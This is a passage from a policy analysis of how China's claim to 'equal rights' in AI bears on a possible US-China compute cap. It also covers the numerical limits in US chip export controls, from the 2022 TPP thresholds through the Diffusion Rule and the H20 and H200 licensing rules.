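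Both sentences of opposition include the word 恶意 ("maliciously") in Chinese, but the translators dropped it. China therefore objects only to malicious obstruction, which leaves room for restrictions that a government can present as well meant. China may need that leeway for restrictions of its own. Arcesati, in *Forum*, a set of expert comments collected by the DigiChina project, pointed to media reports that Beijing might restrict foreign access to Chinese open-source models. American officials would likewise say that their controls protect national security and aren't malicious.

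The word "unilateral" matters more for a compute cap. A cap that China had negotiated and signed would be neither unilateral nor coercive, so these sentences don't rule one out. The Initiative doesn't discuss limits on AI development, so this is an inference, but it means Beijing could sign a cap without contradicting its best-known text on AI.

The last of the eleven suggestions is for "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules for all countries" (权利平等、机会平等、规则平等) in developing and governing AI. The phrase is older than the debate about AI. Xi used it about the world economy in September 2016, before the G20 summit in Hangzhou, and there too it accompanied a call for more representation for developing countries. He was not asking for every country to have the same income, so the phrase is unlikely to mean that every country should have the same number of chips.

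"Equal rules" would still cause the most trouble in a negotiation. China already lives with unequal compute holdings, which it can blame on history or American policy. But a treaty that allowed the United States five times as much compute as China would make inequality a rule that China had agreed to. If this inference is right, a uniform ceiling on the size of a training run would fit the phrase much better than national quotas, even if it left the United States with far more compute in total.

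The same suggestion in the Initiative says that "efforts should be made" to assist developing countries and narrow the gap in AI. It does not specify who should make these efforts, how much help they should provide, or how far the gap should narrow.

So the text gives the most support to a right to be left alone, some to a right to be helped, and almost none to a right to an equal amount. Another passage assumes that some countries will be ahead. In it, China opposes using an "advantage" (优势) in AI technology to manipulate opinion or interfere in other countries, but doesn't object to the advantage itself. The word "advantage" appears only in the Chinese version. Equal amounts for all countries would also be against China's interests. If the world's AI compute were divided equally among the UN's 193 members, each would get about half a percent. China has about 10%, on Epoch AI's count of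 the compute sold since 2022, so it would have to give up 95% of what it has.

The foreign ministry's own summary supports the same reading. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), issued on the day of Xi's speech, lists what the ministry called the core components. These include opposition to exclusive groups, assistance to developing countries, and a general reference to equality and mutual benefit, but not the sentence about equal rights. Beijing has repeated the claim in later speeches, however, so the omission doesn't show that it didn't care about the sentence. In November 2025 it submitted the whole Initiative again to a UN commission on science and technology, as UNCTAD's *Contribution by China* (2025) records.

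### What the United States agreed to in 2024

The Chinese resolution that Washington supported does not contain the phrase "equal rights to develop AI". The General Assembly adopted the resolution, on helping developing countries build their capacity in AI, by consensus on 1 July 2024. It had American support and more than 140 sponsors, according to Lederer's *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution* (2024). Fu Cong, Zhang's successor as ambassador, thanked the United States for its "positive role". China had co-sponsored the American resolution in March. That text also resolved to bridge the divides in AI, according to the policy database AGORA's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024).

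Fu introduced the draft by calling for cooperation on developing and using AI "equally", according to a paraphrase in China Daily's *Resolution aims to bolster global efforts, advocates equitable access to benefits* (2024). The adopted text, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), is worded more cautiously. It says countries should enjoy "equal opportunities" to design, develop and use AI, "while respecting intellectual property rights". The Initiative included equal rights, opportunities and rules, but the resolution keeps only equal opportunities and places them in the preamble, before the paragraphs that call for action.

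The Assembly's resolution also has softer versions of other phrases from the Initiative. China had opposed unilateral coercive measures, but the Assembly expressed concern about "actions inconsistent with international law" that could hinder AI. The United States can share that concern because it regards its export controls as lawful. The Assembly encouraged technology transfers only "on mutually agreed terms", so countries can still refuse to sell chips. The resolution covers only non-military AI, while the United States defends its chip controls largely on military grounds.

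This text does not mention computing power either. The Assembly called for wider access to "infrastructure, knowledge and skills", which could include data centres, though the stated purpose is to connect people to digital networks. The Biden administration could support every paragraph without conceding anything about chips for China, which is presumably why it did. US support is therefore poor evidence that Washington accepted the Chinese idea of equal rights. The Trump administration would probably be less willing to support even this text, given Kratsios's attack on equity as a pretext for centralised control.

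Fu also applied the resolution, which was about developing countries, to US limits on investment in China. One paragraph of the resolution asks for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. On the day the Assembly adopted it, Fu told reporters that American actions did not foster such an environment, according to Lederer. He was criticizing a rule the US Treasury had proposed ten days earlier, which would restrict American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing.

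### From equal rights to computing services

China's next text, *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide* (Wang, 2024), offered other countries modest help, mostly with training. In it, Foreign Minister Wang Yi announced an AI Capacity-Building Action Plan at a UN meeting that China and Zambia hosted on 25 September 2024. He said China would hold ten workshops and seminars by the end of 2025 and was "ready to" work with other countries on AI infrastructure, models and data. Wang repeated the formula of equal rights, opportunities and rules. He didn't mention computing power, although "AI infrastructure" would normally include it.

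In the full speech, Wang also said that countries should not "erect walls, decouple or discriminate" and that AI must not become a tool for maintaining hegemony or "seeking unfair advantages". The ministry's earlier report of the meeting, *Wang Yi Attends the High-level Meeting on International Cooperation on Capacity-building* (2024), has only "pursuing advantages", but the full speech is the better authority. If pursuing any advantage is wrong, then American dominance is wrong at any ratio, and so is any Chinese attempt to get ahead. But a lead that a country earned by building better chips might be acceptable if only unfair advantages are wrong.

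Computing power first appears in the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which China published on 26 July 2025, three days after the White House published its own action plan. The plan proposes speeding up construction of "intelligent computing power" and data centres around the world, and helping the global South "in truly accessing and utilizing AI". The same point includes a "unified computing power standard system". Elsewhere the plan recommends low-power chips to save energy and calls for leading AI countries to collaborate with developing countries on infrastructure.

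The proposed standards could help with a cap. Two countries can't agree on a compute ratio until they agree how to count a Huawei chip against an Nvidia one, and a common standard might settle that. But the passage where China proposed them is about connecting infrastructure and doesn't suggest limits, so this use of the standards is also an inference.

The 2025 plan is milder than the Initiative in other ways. It drops the phrase "equal rights" and no longer mentions exclusive groups, monopolies or coercive measures. All that remains of the complaint about obstruction is a wish to "reduce and remove technology barriers". It also asks for the open flow of "non-sensitive" technology, which implies that some technology is sensitive and need not flow. That would make it hard for Beijing to object to export controls in principle. Beijing could still object to where Washington draws the line,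 since the plan doesn't define "sensitive".

A year later, China formalized its diplomacy in an institution, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai. The signatories included Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Eight more, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of the month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), bringing the total to at least 37.

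The ministry's summary of the agreement describes an independent organisation that aims to develop AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The summary mentions neither equal rights nor computing power. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states, adds that WAICO will widen access to AI technologies and services, harmonise technical standards and support open-source software. None of these functions would allow WAICO to allocate chips or restrict what a member builds.

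WAICO is also in tension with China's earlier position. In the Initiative, China supported discussions within the UN framework about a new AI institution, and Wang said in 2024 that a mechanism open to all countries belonged within that framework. WAICO follows the purposes of the UN Charter but is outside the UN. Secretary-General António Guterres did not appear to object. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that he called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's Initiative and said that every nation needed a seat at the table.

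The day after the signing, China's main planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, issued an AI Development Cooperation Action Plan with eight sets of actions. The consultancy Trivium China described it as WAICO's to-do list in *New Action Plan details China's Global South AI push* (2026), although the plan doesn't name the organisation. In the set on computing power, the Commission proposes to link up AI computing facilities, provide developing countries with computing services, and build infrastructure that runs on green energy, according to the Chinese text published by Yicai.

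This is the most direct offer of compute in any of these texts. The Commission describes the services as 普惠, roughly "of benefit to everyone", a word Chinese officials also use for financial inclusion. Xinhua's *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan Released* (2026) translates the heading as "inclusive access to AI computing power". Inclusive access means that no country goes without, but it does not mean equal access, and it is compatible with any ratio between the countries with the most compute. The Commission is also offering services rather than chips. A ministry in Tanzania could run a model on a Chinese data centre without owning any compute, and China could later withdraw the service.

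The plan gives no quantities, prices or dates. China would struggle to provide large quantities, because its own developers are so short of chips that they rent them abroad, and Chinese labs can't use any chip that is serving another country's health ministry.

In a speech in Shanghai on the same day, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) urged countries to help the global South build capacity and to "prevent creating new historical injustice in AI". He had opened with the steam engine, electricity and the internet, so the old injustice is probably that of earlier industrial revolutions, which left much of the world behind. The idea is stronger than equal rights in one respect, because "injustice" suggests that it would be wrong for a country to end up without AI even if it had every right to develop it. But the remedy Xi proposed was training and cooperation, and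 he did not mention equal rights or computing power in the speech.

He did raise the complaint about obstruction in his remarks on safety. He said countries should oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and should not place one country's security above that of others. He then announced 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, application centres with six regional groupings, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. Spread across roughly 130 developing countries, the training comes to about eight places per country per year.

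| Text | Wording on equality | Passages on computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Equal rights to develop and use AI; equal rights, opportunities and rules | None |
| UN resolution 78/311, July 2024 | Equal opportunities | None |
| Wang's speech on the capacity-building plan, September 2024 | Equal rights, opportunities and rules | None |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | Fair and equitable development | Faster construction worldwide; common standards; low-power chips |
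| WAICO agreement, as summarised by the foreign ministry, July 2026 | "Fair" development | None |
| AI Development Cooperation Action Plan, July 2026 | Fairness and non-discrimination | Linked facilities; services for developing countries; green energy |
| Xi's speech, July 2026 | "Just and equitable" governance | None |

Equal rights and computing power never appear in the same text. China claims equality in AI generally, and mentions computing power only when offering infrastructure and services. To claim an equal right to compute, a Chinese negotiator would have to combine the 2023 Initiative with the 2025 and 2026 plans. That would be reasonable, because developing advanced AI requires compute, but Beijing has not done it in these documents.

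### For poorer countries, or against chip controls?

Many developing countries appear to accept the claim as stated. Wang counted 143 co-sponsors for the UN resolution, about three quarters of the UN's members. At the 2026 conference, according to Fudan University's *Advancing Inclusive AI Development through Global Governance* (2026), Cameroon's telecommunications minister said that global governance must not marginalise developing countries, and Sri Lanka's deputy minister for the digital economy asked for rules that would narrow the gap between North and South. Johanna Costigan, writing in the DigiChina collection, thought China's offers would be influential in countries without leading AI labs, which is most of the world. The Biden administration's short-lived diffusion rules would have limited chip sales to much of the world, including some of these countries.

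China has offered very little of what poorer countries lack. Eight training places a year add no computing capacity, and the computing services have no budget attached. China also stands to gain customers. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, in the same collection, described WAICO as a route for moving the global South onto Chinese AI technology. Governments often promote principles that also help their exporters, so this doesn't make the principle insincere, just as American exports don't make Kratsios's offer of partnership insincere. But the limited offer and the commercial benefit suggest that China treats the right to help as something it can satisfy at little expense and on its own terms.

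The case for reading equal rights as an argument against US chip controls rests on Chinese officials' more specific statements. Zhang complained of a country that maliciously obstructs others, and the Chinese text of the Initiative uses the same adverb. The foreign ministry's summary left out the sentence on equal rights but kept the opposition to exclusive groups. Fu used a resolution on capacity building to criticize an American investment rule, and Xi's remark about overstretching national security describes Washington's usual justification for its controls. A country like Laos has much less reason than China to worry about who is allowed to buy a cluster of 100,000 advanced chips, because it could not afford one.

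However, none of the texts in the table mentions US chip controls or criticises the United States by name, and the one that covers computing power at most length contains no complaint about obstruction. The language of equality between states is also much older than the controls. If Beijing cared only about chips, it could have left out the workshops, the weather warnings and WAICO, and it probably wouldn't have accepted a UN resolution that Washington could so easily support.

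In any negotiation with the United States over compute, China would probably invoke equal rights mainly to oppose US chip controls, though its concern for poorer countries seems real. If the United States lifted every control but gave poor countries nothing, Chinese firms would buy the chips they wanted and China's complaint about obstruction would lose most of its force, while Cameroon would be no better off. If the United States instead built data centres across Africa but kept its controls on China, Cameroon might be satisfied, but it is very hard to believe that China would be.

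Chinese officials can avoid choosing between the two causes by counting China as a developing country. Wang spoke of "fellow developing countries" throughout his offer of help, and if China is one of them, then chip controls aimed at China also burden the developing world. Costigan called that claim increasingly strained, and it becomes harder to sustain each time China announces progress in its own AI industry.

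## Does China seek equality or leadership for itself?

Chinese officials were planning to lead in AI years before Xi claimed equal rights to it for every country. In July 2017 the State Council issued a national AI plan. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the plan called for Chinese AI to match that of the most advanced countries by 2020 and lead the world in some technologies by 2025. By 2030 China was to be "the world's primary AI innovation center" and to occupy "the commanding heights of AI technology".

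The 2030 goal is vaguer in Chinese than in English. Chinese has no articles, and 主要 can mean "major" as well as "primary", so the State Council may have wanted China to become only one of the world's major centres. Several countries can also be "world-leading" at once. The numerical targets were for the size of the AI industry, whose core was to exceed 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) by 2030. None concerned computing power, and the State Council admitted that China lacked major original results in high-end chips.

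Xi discussed AI with the Politburo, the two dozen or so officials at the top of the Communist Party, on 25 April 2025, in their second study session on AI after one in 2018. According to Xinhua's summary, he told them to "face disparities head-on" and set out what China must do to "win superiority" in AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published the summary in English as *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025).

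"Superiority" is probably too strong a translation of 优势, an everyday word for an advantage of any size. Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, translates the full phrase, 赢得优势, as "gain the advantage", and *Xi urges sound AI advancement* (Cao, 2025), a China Daily report, uses "competitive edge". The Global AI Governance Initiative also uses the word 优势 and doesn't object to having an advantage, so Xi can pursue one without contradicting its literal wording.

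He meant to get there through self-reliance (自立自强). He wanted China to master high-end chips and basic software, and to build AI systems that are 自主可控, which CSET translates as "autonomously controllable". An editor's note in DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI* (2025), a collection of expert comments, explains the first half of that term as "independent of problematic foreign dependencies or interference". Xi ended with the message China gives other countries, calling AI a potential international public good and promising to help the global South.

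Xinhua published the summary, so it is not a record of what Chinese leaders say in private. Arcesati points out that outsiders see only summaries of Xi's remarks at these sessions. Comparing China's foreign and domestic statements therefore means comparing two kinds of public text, one written mainly for other governments and the other mainly for Chinese officials.

### The Five-Year Plan

Both messages appear in the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030), which the legislature approved in March 2026. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a Washington economics think tank, counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the previous one.

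The language of leadership depends heavily on one word, 制高点, which means high ground from which an army can command the land around it. In the Chinese text, the National People's Congress's *China 15th Five Year Plan* (2026), officials call on the country to seize the 制高点 of technological development, and later that of AI's industrial applications. *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, a translation by EUCLERA, a project on Chinese legal reform, uses "a dominant position" in the first passage and "strategic advantages" in the second. A bilingual edition, *China's 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, uses "commanding heights" in the AI passage.

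The Chinese text uses the same word, 制高点, for technology in general and for AI, but EUCLERA translates it differently in each place. Someone who read only the translation might conclude that China had adopted the American goal of dominance for technology in general and a milder goal for AI. EUCLERA also says companies should have a "dominant position" in innovation, where the Chinese, 主体地位, means only that they should play the main part. Still, 制高点 is a competitive word, because it literally means high ground that opposing armies can't both hold. Chinese officials use it freely. The website of the Digital China Summit (2025) reported that the science minister, Yin Hejun, had applied it to the technologies of the future.

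The domestic plan's language of equality comes a chapter after its passage on AI applications. There, officials call for a global AI ecosystem marked by 平权, or "equal rights", and for support to the global South. In the same section, a passage on digital partnerships includes a proposal to explore building computing facilities offshore. China's diplomatic texts never mention equal rights and computing power together. The domestic plan mentions both but doesn't connect them.

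The plan is most specific about chips. To achieve decisive breakthroughs in integrated circuits and several other technologies, it promises 超常规措施, which EUCLERA translates as "unconventional measures" and MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) as "extraordinary measures". High-performance AI chips come first in a list of research priorities for AI. They are an obvious priority, given that Huawei's output this year is about 4% of Nvidia's, measured in computing power.

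The chapter on computing power covers regional clusters of data centres, government purchases of computing services, and lower costs for small companies. It also mentions studying the case for "ultra-large" AI clusters. EUCLERA's "feasibility studies" is closer to the Chinese verb, 论证, than the bilingual edition's wording, which suggests a decision to build them. The chapter gives no figure for how much compute China should have and does not compare China with the United States.

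In the DigiChina collection on the plan, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China thought American export controls had pushed China to get more work out of its existing hardware. The plan provides for a national platform to monitor computing power and send jobs to data centres with spare capacity. If that succeeds, China will gain usable computing power without changing the compute ratio.

Chinese diplomats object that other countries keep technology from China, while officials at home plan to make China self-reliant so that it no longer needs that technology. Sinocism called the April session "more bad news for Nvidia in China". The two positions fit together awkwardly, but they are compatible if self-reliance is meant to protect China against the next round of controls. They suggest that Beijing would object more to a cap on its own chip production than to a uniform ceiling on the size of training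 runs, which would not restrict its chip industry. This is an inference, since none of these texts discusses a cap.

American officials also tailor their message to their audience, offering partnership abroad and promising dominance at home. Chorzempa saw striking similarities between the US AI Action Plan and the Chinese plan, in which officials speak of winning the strategic initiative in "fierce international competition". Since both governments do this, it is poor evidence that either is insincere. Beijing at least repeats its foreign message about equality between countries in its domestic plan, while Washington's main domestic texts on AI contain nothing comparable.

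### What China says about military AI

In its best-known statement on military AI, China objects to an overwhelming lead but not to a smaller one. In a position paper submitted to a UN conference on conventional weapons in Geneva in December 2021, it urged all countries, especially major ones, not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. In November 2025 the State Council's information office published a white paper on arms control that treats AI, like outer space and cyberspace, as a new field that needs international rules.

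A country that objects to another's absolute advantage is asking for much less than parity. An absolute advantage is presumably one so large that the weaker side could neither defend itself nor retaliate. If that took a compute ratio of 10:1, China could object to 12:1 and accept 8:1, whereas a government that demanded parity would have to reject even 2:1. Beijing has not specified this threshold, which may depend more on how armies use AI than on how many chips each country owns. By the same principle, China can't consistently seek an absolute advantage of its own, but it can seek a smaller one.

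China's record on nuclear weapons suggests that it takes this distinction seriously. China repeats in the 2025 white paper that it keeps its nuclear forces at the minimum its security requires and that the countries with the largest arsenals should cut theirs first. SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, estimated that in January 2025 the United States had about 3,700 warheads in its military stockpile and China had about 600, a ratio of about 6:1. The gap was much wider for decades, and China did not demand equal numbers.

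This precedent is limited evidence for two reasons. First, China has refused to negotiate limits on its warheads while the gap lasts, and its arsenal is growing faster than any other country's. Second, a few hundred warheads that survive an attack can deter a country with thousands, but nobody knows whether a small stock of AI chips would provide similar protection.

China is also working on military AI. According to the defence publisher Janes, the Five-Year Plan prioritises the army's move to "intelligentised" warfare, with an emphasis on AI and on unmanned and autonomous systems. This is consistent with opposing absolute advantage, but it also supports the American argument that chips sold to China could serve its army.

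### Is China a developing country?

China's claim to belong to the developing world is reasonable when judged by income. The Five-Year Plan puts China's gross domestic product at more than 140 trillion yuan, or about 100,000 yuan ($14,000) for each of its 1.4 billion people. That is roughly a sixth of the American figure per person.

The claim is much weaker in AI. By Epoch AI's count, China has about 10% of the world's AI compute, more than half as much as all countries other than China and the United States combined. Costigan called the claim increasingly strained given China's growing economic and political power. She also doubted that Beijing would apply its principles evenly. For example, Taiwan is building its own language model to depend less on Chinese data and models, and she found it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that effort.

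China can keep calling itself a developing country while giving up some of the privileges of that status. In September 2025 Premier Li Qiang announced that China would not seek new special treatment in World Trade Organization negotiations, where developing countries can claim it. Chinese officials said at the time that China was still a developing country.

Classifying China as a developing country would matter a lot if a compute agreement exempted such countries. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set no limit on China's greenhouse gas emissions because it treated China as a developing country. Months before governments adopted it, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that limited American emissions without committing developing countries to limits. A compute cap with a similar exemption would probably face even stronger opposition in Washington, because China is the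 country Americans would most want it to cover.

### A step towards leadership, or protection from exclusion?

One explanation is that China wants equality only until it can lead. The deadlines it set in 2017 follow that order, from keeping pace in 2020 to world leadership in 2030. Chinese planners have also become more confident. Meicen Sun, a researcher quoted by MIT FutureTech, recalled that five years earlier they had mostly wanted not to fall too far behind the United States. Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels, reads the new plan as aiming to make China "the world's dominant technological power". Paul Triolo of the Asia Society concluded from the April 2025 session that for Xi and the Politburo it was "game on for AI supremacy".

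The order of the deadlines is weak evidence that China's interest in equality is temporary, because any country that is behind has to catch up before it can lead. None of the Chinese texts describes equal rights as a temporary stage.

The other explanation is that China mainly wants to make sure nobody can shut it out. Xi told the Politburo to concentrate on the technologies that Washington restricts. Despite his remark about supremacy, Triolo thought Chinese leaders probably saw falling behind as an existential threat, along with American policies that would give Washington a veto over where advanced AI could go. Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times (2026), listed access to technology and looser export controls among the things China truly cares about. He accused the United States of seeking rules that would lock other countries into permanent disadvantage. Chen doesn't speak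 for the government, but Xi made a related complaint in his July 2026 remarks on national security.

Fear of exclusion seems to be the better explanation for the passages on chips, because they deal with things China can't count on buying. That fear doesn't explain why China also wants to lead. The ambition to lead is just as official, and nothing in these texts suggests that China would stop at equality.

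The Five-Year Plan calls for China to seize the high ground in AI's industrial applications, not in the size of models or data centres. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher who commented on the April session, believed that China thought it could win its competition with the United States through adoption. Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, told a World Economic Forum panel in June 2026 that China's greatest advantage was its many factories and uses for AI, and had never been about building the largest model. Leading in applications takes a great deal of compute to run models, and China is short of it. China Electronics News (2026), a trade newspaper, repeated the call to seize the high ground in August but conceded that the supply of computing power was still inadequate. Leading in applications doesn't require the world's largest training run, however, so China might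 find a ceiling on training runs easier to accept than a cap on its total stock of compute.

While China is behind, both explanations predict that it will demand access to chips, oppose controls and build its own industry. They differ more in the kind of agreement China would want. A government that mainly feared exclusion would value a long agreement with guaranteed supplies of chips, even at an unequal ratio. A government that expected to overtake the United States would prefer a short one, or a ceiling that rose as its own factories improved.

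## What limits has Washington put in numbers on other countries' chips?

Since 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has set limits on the power of a single chip, the number of chips a country may import, the share of a company's compute that may sit abroad, and China's purchases of a chip relative to American purchases of the same chip. None of these rules caps China's total compute. American leaders have never said how large a lead in AI would be enough, but the officials who license chip exports have had to be more precise because exporters need to know whether they may ship a particular chip to a particular buyer.

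### Limits on a single chip

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring a licence to send China any chip that both scored at least 4,800 on the measure now called TPP and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training large models, scores 4,992 and exchanges data at exactly 600, so officials very probably chose both thresholds to cover it. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) says the rule was meant to stop certain foreign armies and intelligence services from developing advanced AI and weapons modelling, but this aim does not explain why the threshold was set at 4,800.

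Nvidia got around the rule with the H800, which needed no licence because it exchanged data with other chips at only 400 gigabytes per second. It still matched the H100 in the 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic that AI mostly uses. Chinese companies could legally buy the H800 for most of 2023, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the condition about connections, so any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence. To stop companies from replacing one powerful chip with several small ones, it also added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 needed a licence if its density was at least 5.92, and exporters had to notify BIS before shipping some weaker chips. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced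 Chips* reports that BIS would also presume denial of licence applications for Macau and all 22 countries under a US arms embargo, and that a company headquartered in any of them would need a licence wherever it took delivery.

Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to fit under the new limits. It performs 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 2,368. Exporters had to give notice for chips with a TPP of at least 2,400, or at least 1,600 if the density was 3.2 or more. The H20's density is about 2.9, so it met neither condition.

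Because the threshold is fixed, the permitted gap widens as new chips become more powerful, without BIS having to change the number. A chip with a TPP just under 4,800 is almost as powerful as an A100, but an H100 is 3.3 times as powerful as that chip, and Nvidia's B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, is 7.5 times as powerful. The widening gap suits a government that wants as large a lead as possible.

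Beijing challenged the 2022 controls at the World Trade Organization that December. In August 2023 it began requiring licenses to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. Most observers saw this as retaliation.

### National quotas and company shares

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was Washington's only attempt to set a limit on compute for most of the world's countries. It required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere, on the grounds that exporting them, even to an ally, increases the risk of theft or diversion.

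The rule divided countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could import chips almost freely. China and the other countries under arms embargoes still faced a presumption of denial. Each country in the middle tier, which included India, Brazil, Israel and Poland, received a quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim final rule on export controls* gives the equivalent as roughly 50,000 H100s. A government that signed a security agreement with Washington could double its quota.

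The quotas were less strict than they look, because they didn't count small orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year per buyer or chips for data-centre companies that Washington had approved. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes two kinds of approval. A "national" approval let a company build in one country, where it could have accumulated around 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027. Companies from the United States and its close allies could also seek a "universal" approval, which let them build almost anywhere.

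Universal approval limited where companies could put their compute. An American company had to keep at least 50% in the United States, with no more than 25% outside the United States and the allied tier, and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. If it owned a million H100s, it had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States and could put up to 70,000 in India. The minimum ratio of its American to Indian compute was therefore about 7:1.

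That is close to the current ratio between the American and Chinese stocks, but the rule is a poor precedent for a US-China cap. It applied to each company separately, and it restricted where American companies built, not what Indian companies owned. China's share under the rule was zero. The rule does show that officials were willing to write a minimum American share into a regulation, at least for American companies.

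Nvidia and other sellers objected to the rule, as did many governments in the middle tier. Several Republican senators urged the Trump administration to withdraw it, arguing that countries with quotas would turn to Chinese suppliers. In May 2025, days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, BIS also promised a replacement.

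The quotas failed because they annoyed friendly countries and American exporters. Nobody in the administration seems to have objected to keeping most advanced compute in America. The promised replacement had not appeared a year later, which left lawyers unsure how much of the rule still applied. One doubt was whether Chinese-headquartered companies still needed licences everywhere. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports guidance that they did, because that requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule.

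On the day it abandoned the quotas, BIS also warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate US export controls. China's Commerce Ministry replied that anyone who helped carry out such measures might be breaking Chinese law, so a buyer in a third country faced legal risk whether it used Huawei's chips or refused them.

### The H20: banned in April, allowed in July

On 9 April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, although Nvidia had built the chip to comply with the 2023 thresholds. Officials were now worried about memory speed as well as computing power. The H20 moves data to and from its memory faster than an H100 does, and a chip running a model for users often spends more time waiting for data from memory than calculating. The government said the H20 could end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took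 a $4.5 billion charge as a result of the licence requirement.

The administration reversed itself in July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that China would get only Nvidia's fourth-best chip, and that Washington wanted to sell Chinese developers enough to get them addicted to American technology. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from these sales. Trump called the H20 obsolete and said he might allow a version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chip with its power cut by 30% to 50%.

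Lutnick's "fourth-best" rule doesn't fix a ratio, because Nvidia's fourth-best chip could have half the power of its best or a twentieth. Trump's remark implies a per-chip ratio of between 1.4:1 and 2:1, but he was speaking off the cuff and BIS never adopted that ratio. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, objected that the government's share of the revenue gave it an incentive to approve sales that would strengthen Chinese AI.

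Beijing was also unenthusiastic about the H20. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip, including a possible "back door" that would let outsiders track or disable it. Nvidia denied building one. Officials then reportedly discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20, and in September they told large technology firms to stop ordering another Nvidia model made for China. Lutnick's talk of addiction probably added to Beijing's reluctance, because Xi Jinping's policy of self-reliance is meant to end such dependence.

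### The H200 rule: 50% of what?

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% going to the US government. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes him as saying the policy would support American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers. Nvidia still could not sell its newest chips in China.

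The H200 has nearly seven times the H20's TPP. The following ratios, inferred from Nvidia's specifications, show how much the policy on a single chip has changed.

| Period | Strongest Nvidia chip China could legally buy | Nvidia chip available to Americans | Ratio per chip, by TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | H800 | H100 | 1:1 |
| 2024 | H20 | H100 | 7:1 |
| August 2025 | H20 | B200 | 15:1 |
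| January 2026 | H200, with a licence | B200 | 2.3:1 |

The last ratio would be nearly 4:1 if measured against the newer B300, mainly because the B300 is so fast on 4-bit numbers. Even so, the move from 15:1 to 2.3:1 in five months suggests that the US government had no settled view of how far behind China's chips should be.

In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned Trump's announcement into a regulation, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well within both limits. AMD's MI325X, the other chip that BIS names, has a TPP of about 20,900, so officials apparently set the TPP limit to make it eligible.

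The rule's 50% limit on volume applies to each chip model separately, not to all American chips together. An exporter must show that the total TPP of the chip it sends to China and Macau will be no more than 50% of the total TPP of the same chip shipped to customers in the United States for use there. The American total covers shipments from the day the chip first went on sale to the date of the licence application. If Nvidia has shipped a million H200s for use in the United States, it can apply to ship up to 500,000 to China and Macau.

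The American total excludes every other chip model, as well as chips that American companies install in foreign data centres. It is also cumulative, so the 2:1 limit does not apply separately to each year's purchases. In a year when American customers bought no H200s because they had moved on to newer chips, China could still buy 500,000 if it had bought none before.

Suppose, in round numbers, that an older chip counts as one unit of compute and a newer one as four. Suppose also that Americans have bought a million of each, while China has bought as many of the older chip as the rule allows and has made some chips of its own.

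| Source of compute | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older chip | 1 million units | 0.5 million units | 2:1 |
| Newer chip | 4 million units | 0 | – |
| All American chips | 5 million units | 0.5 million units | 10:1 |
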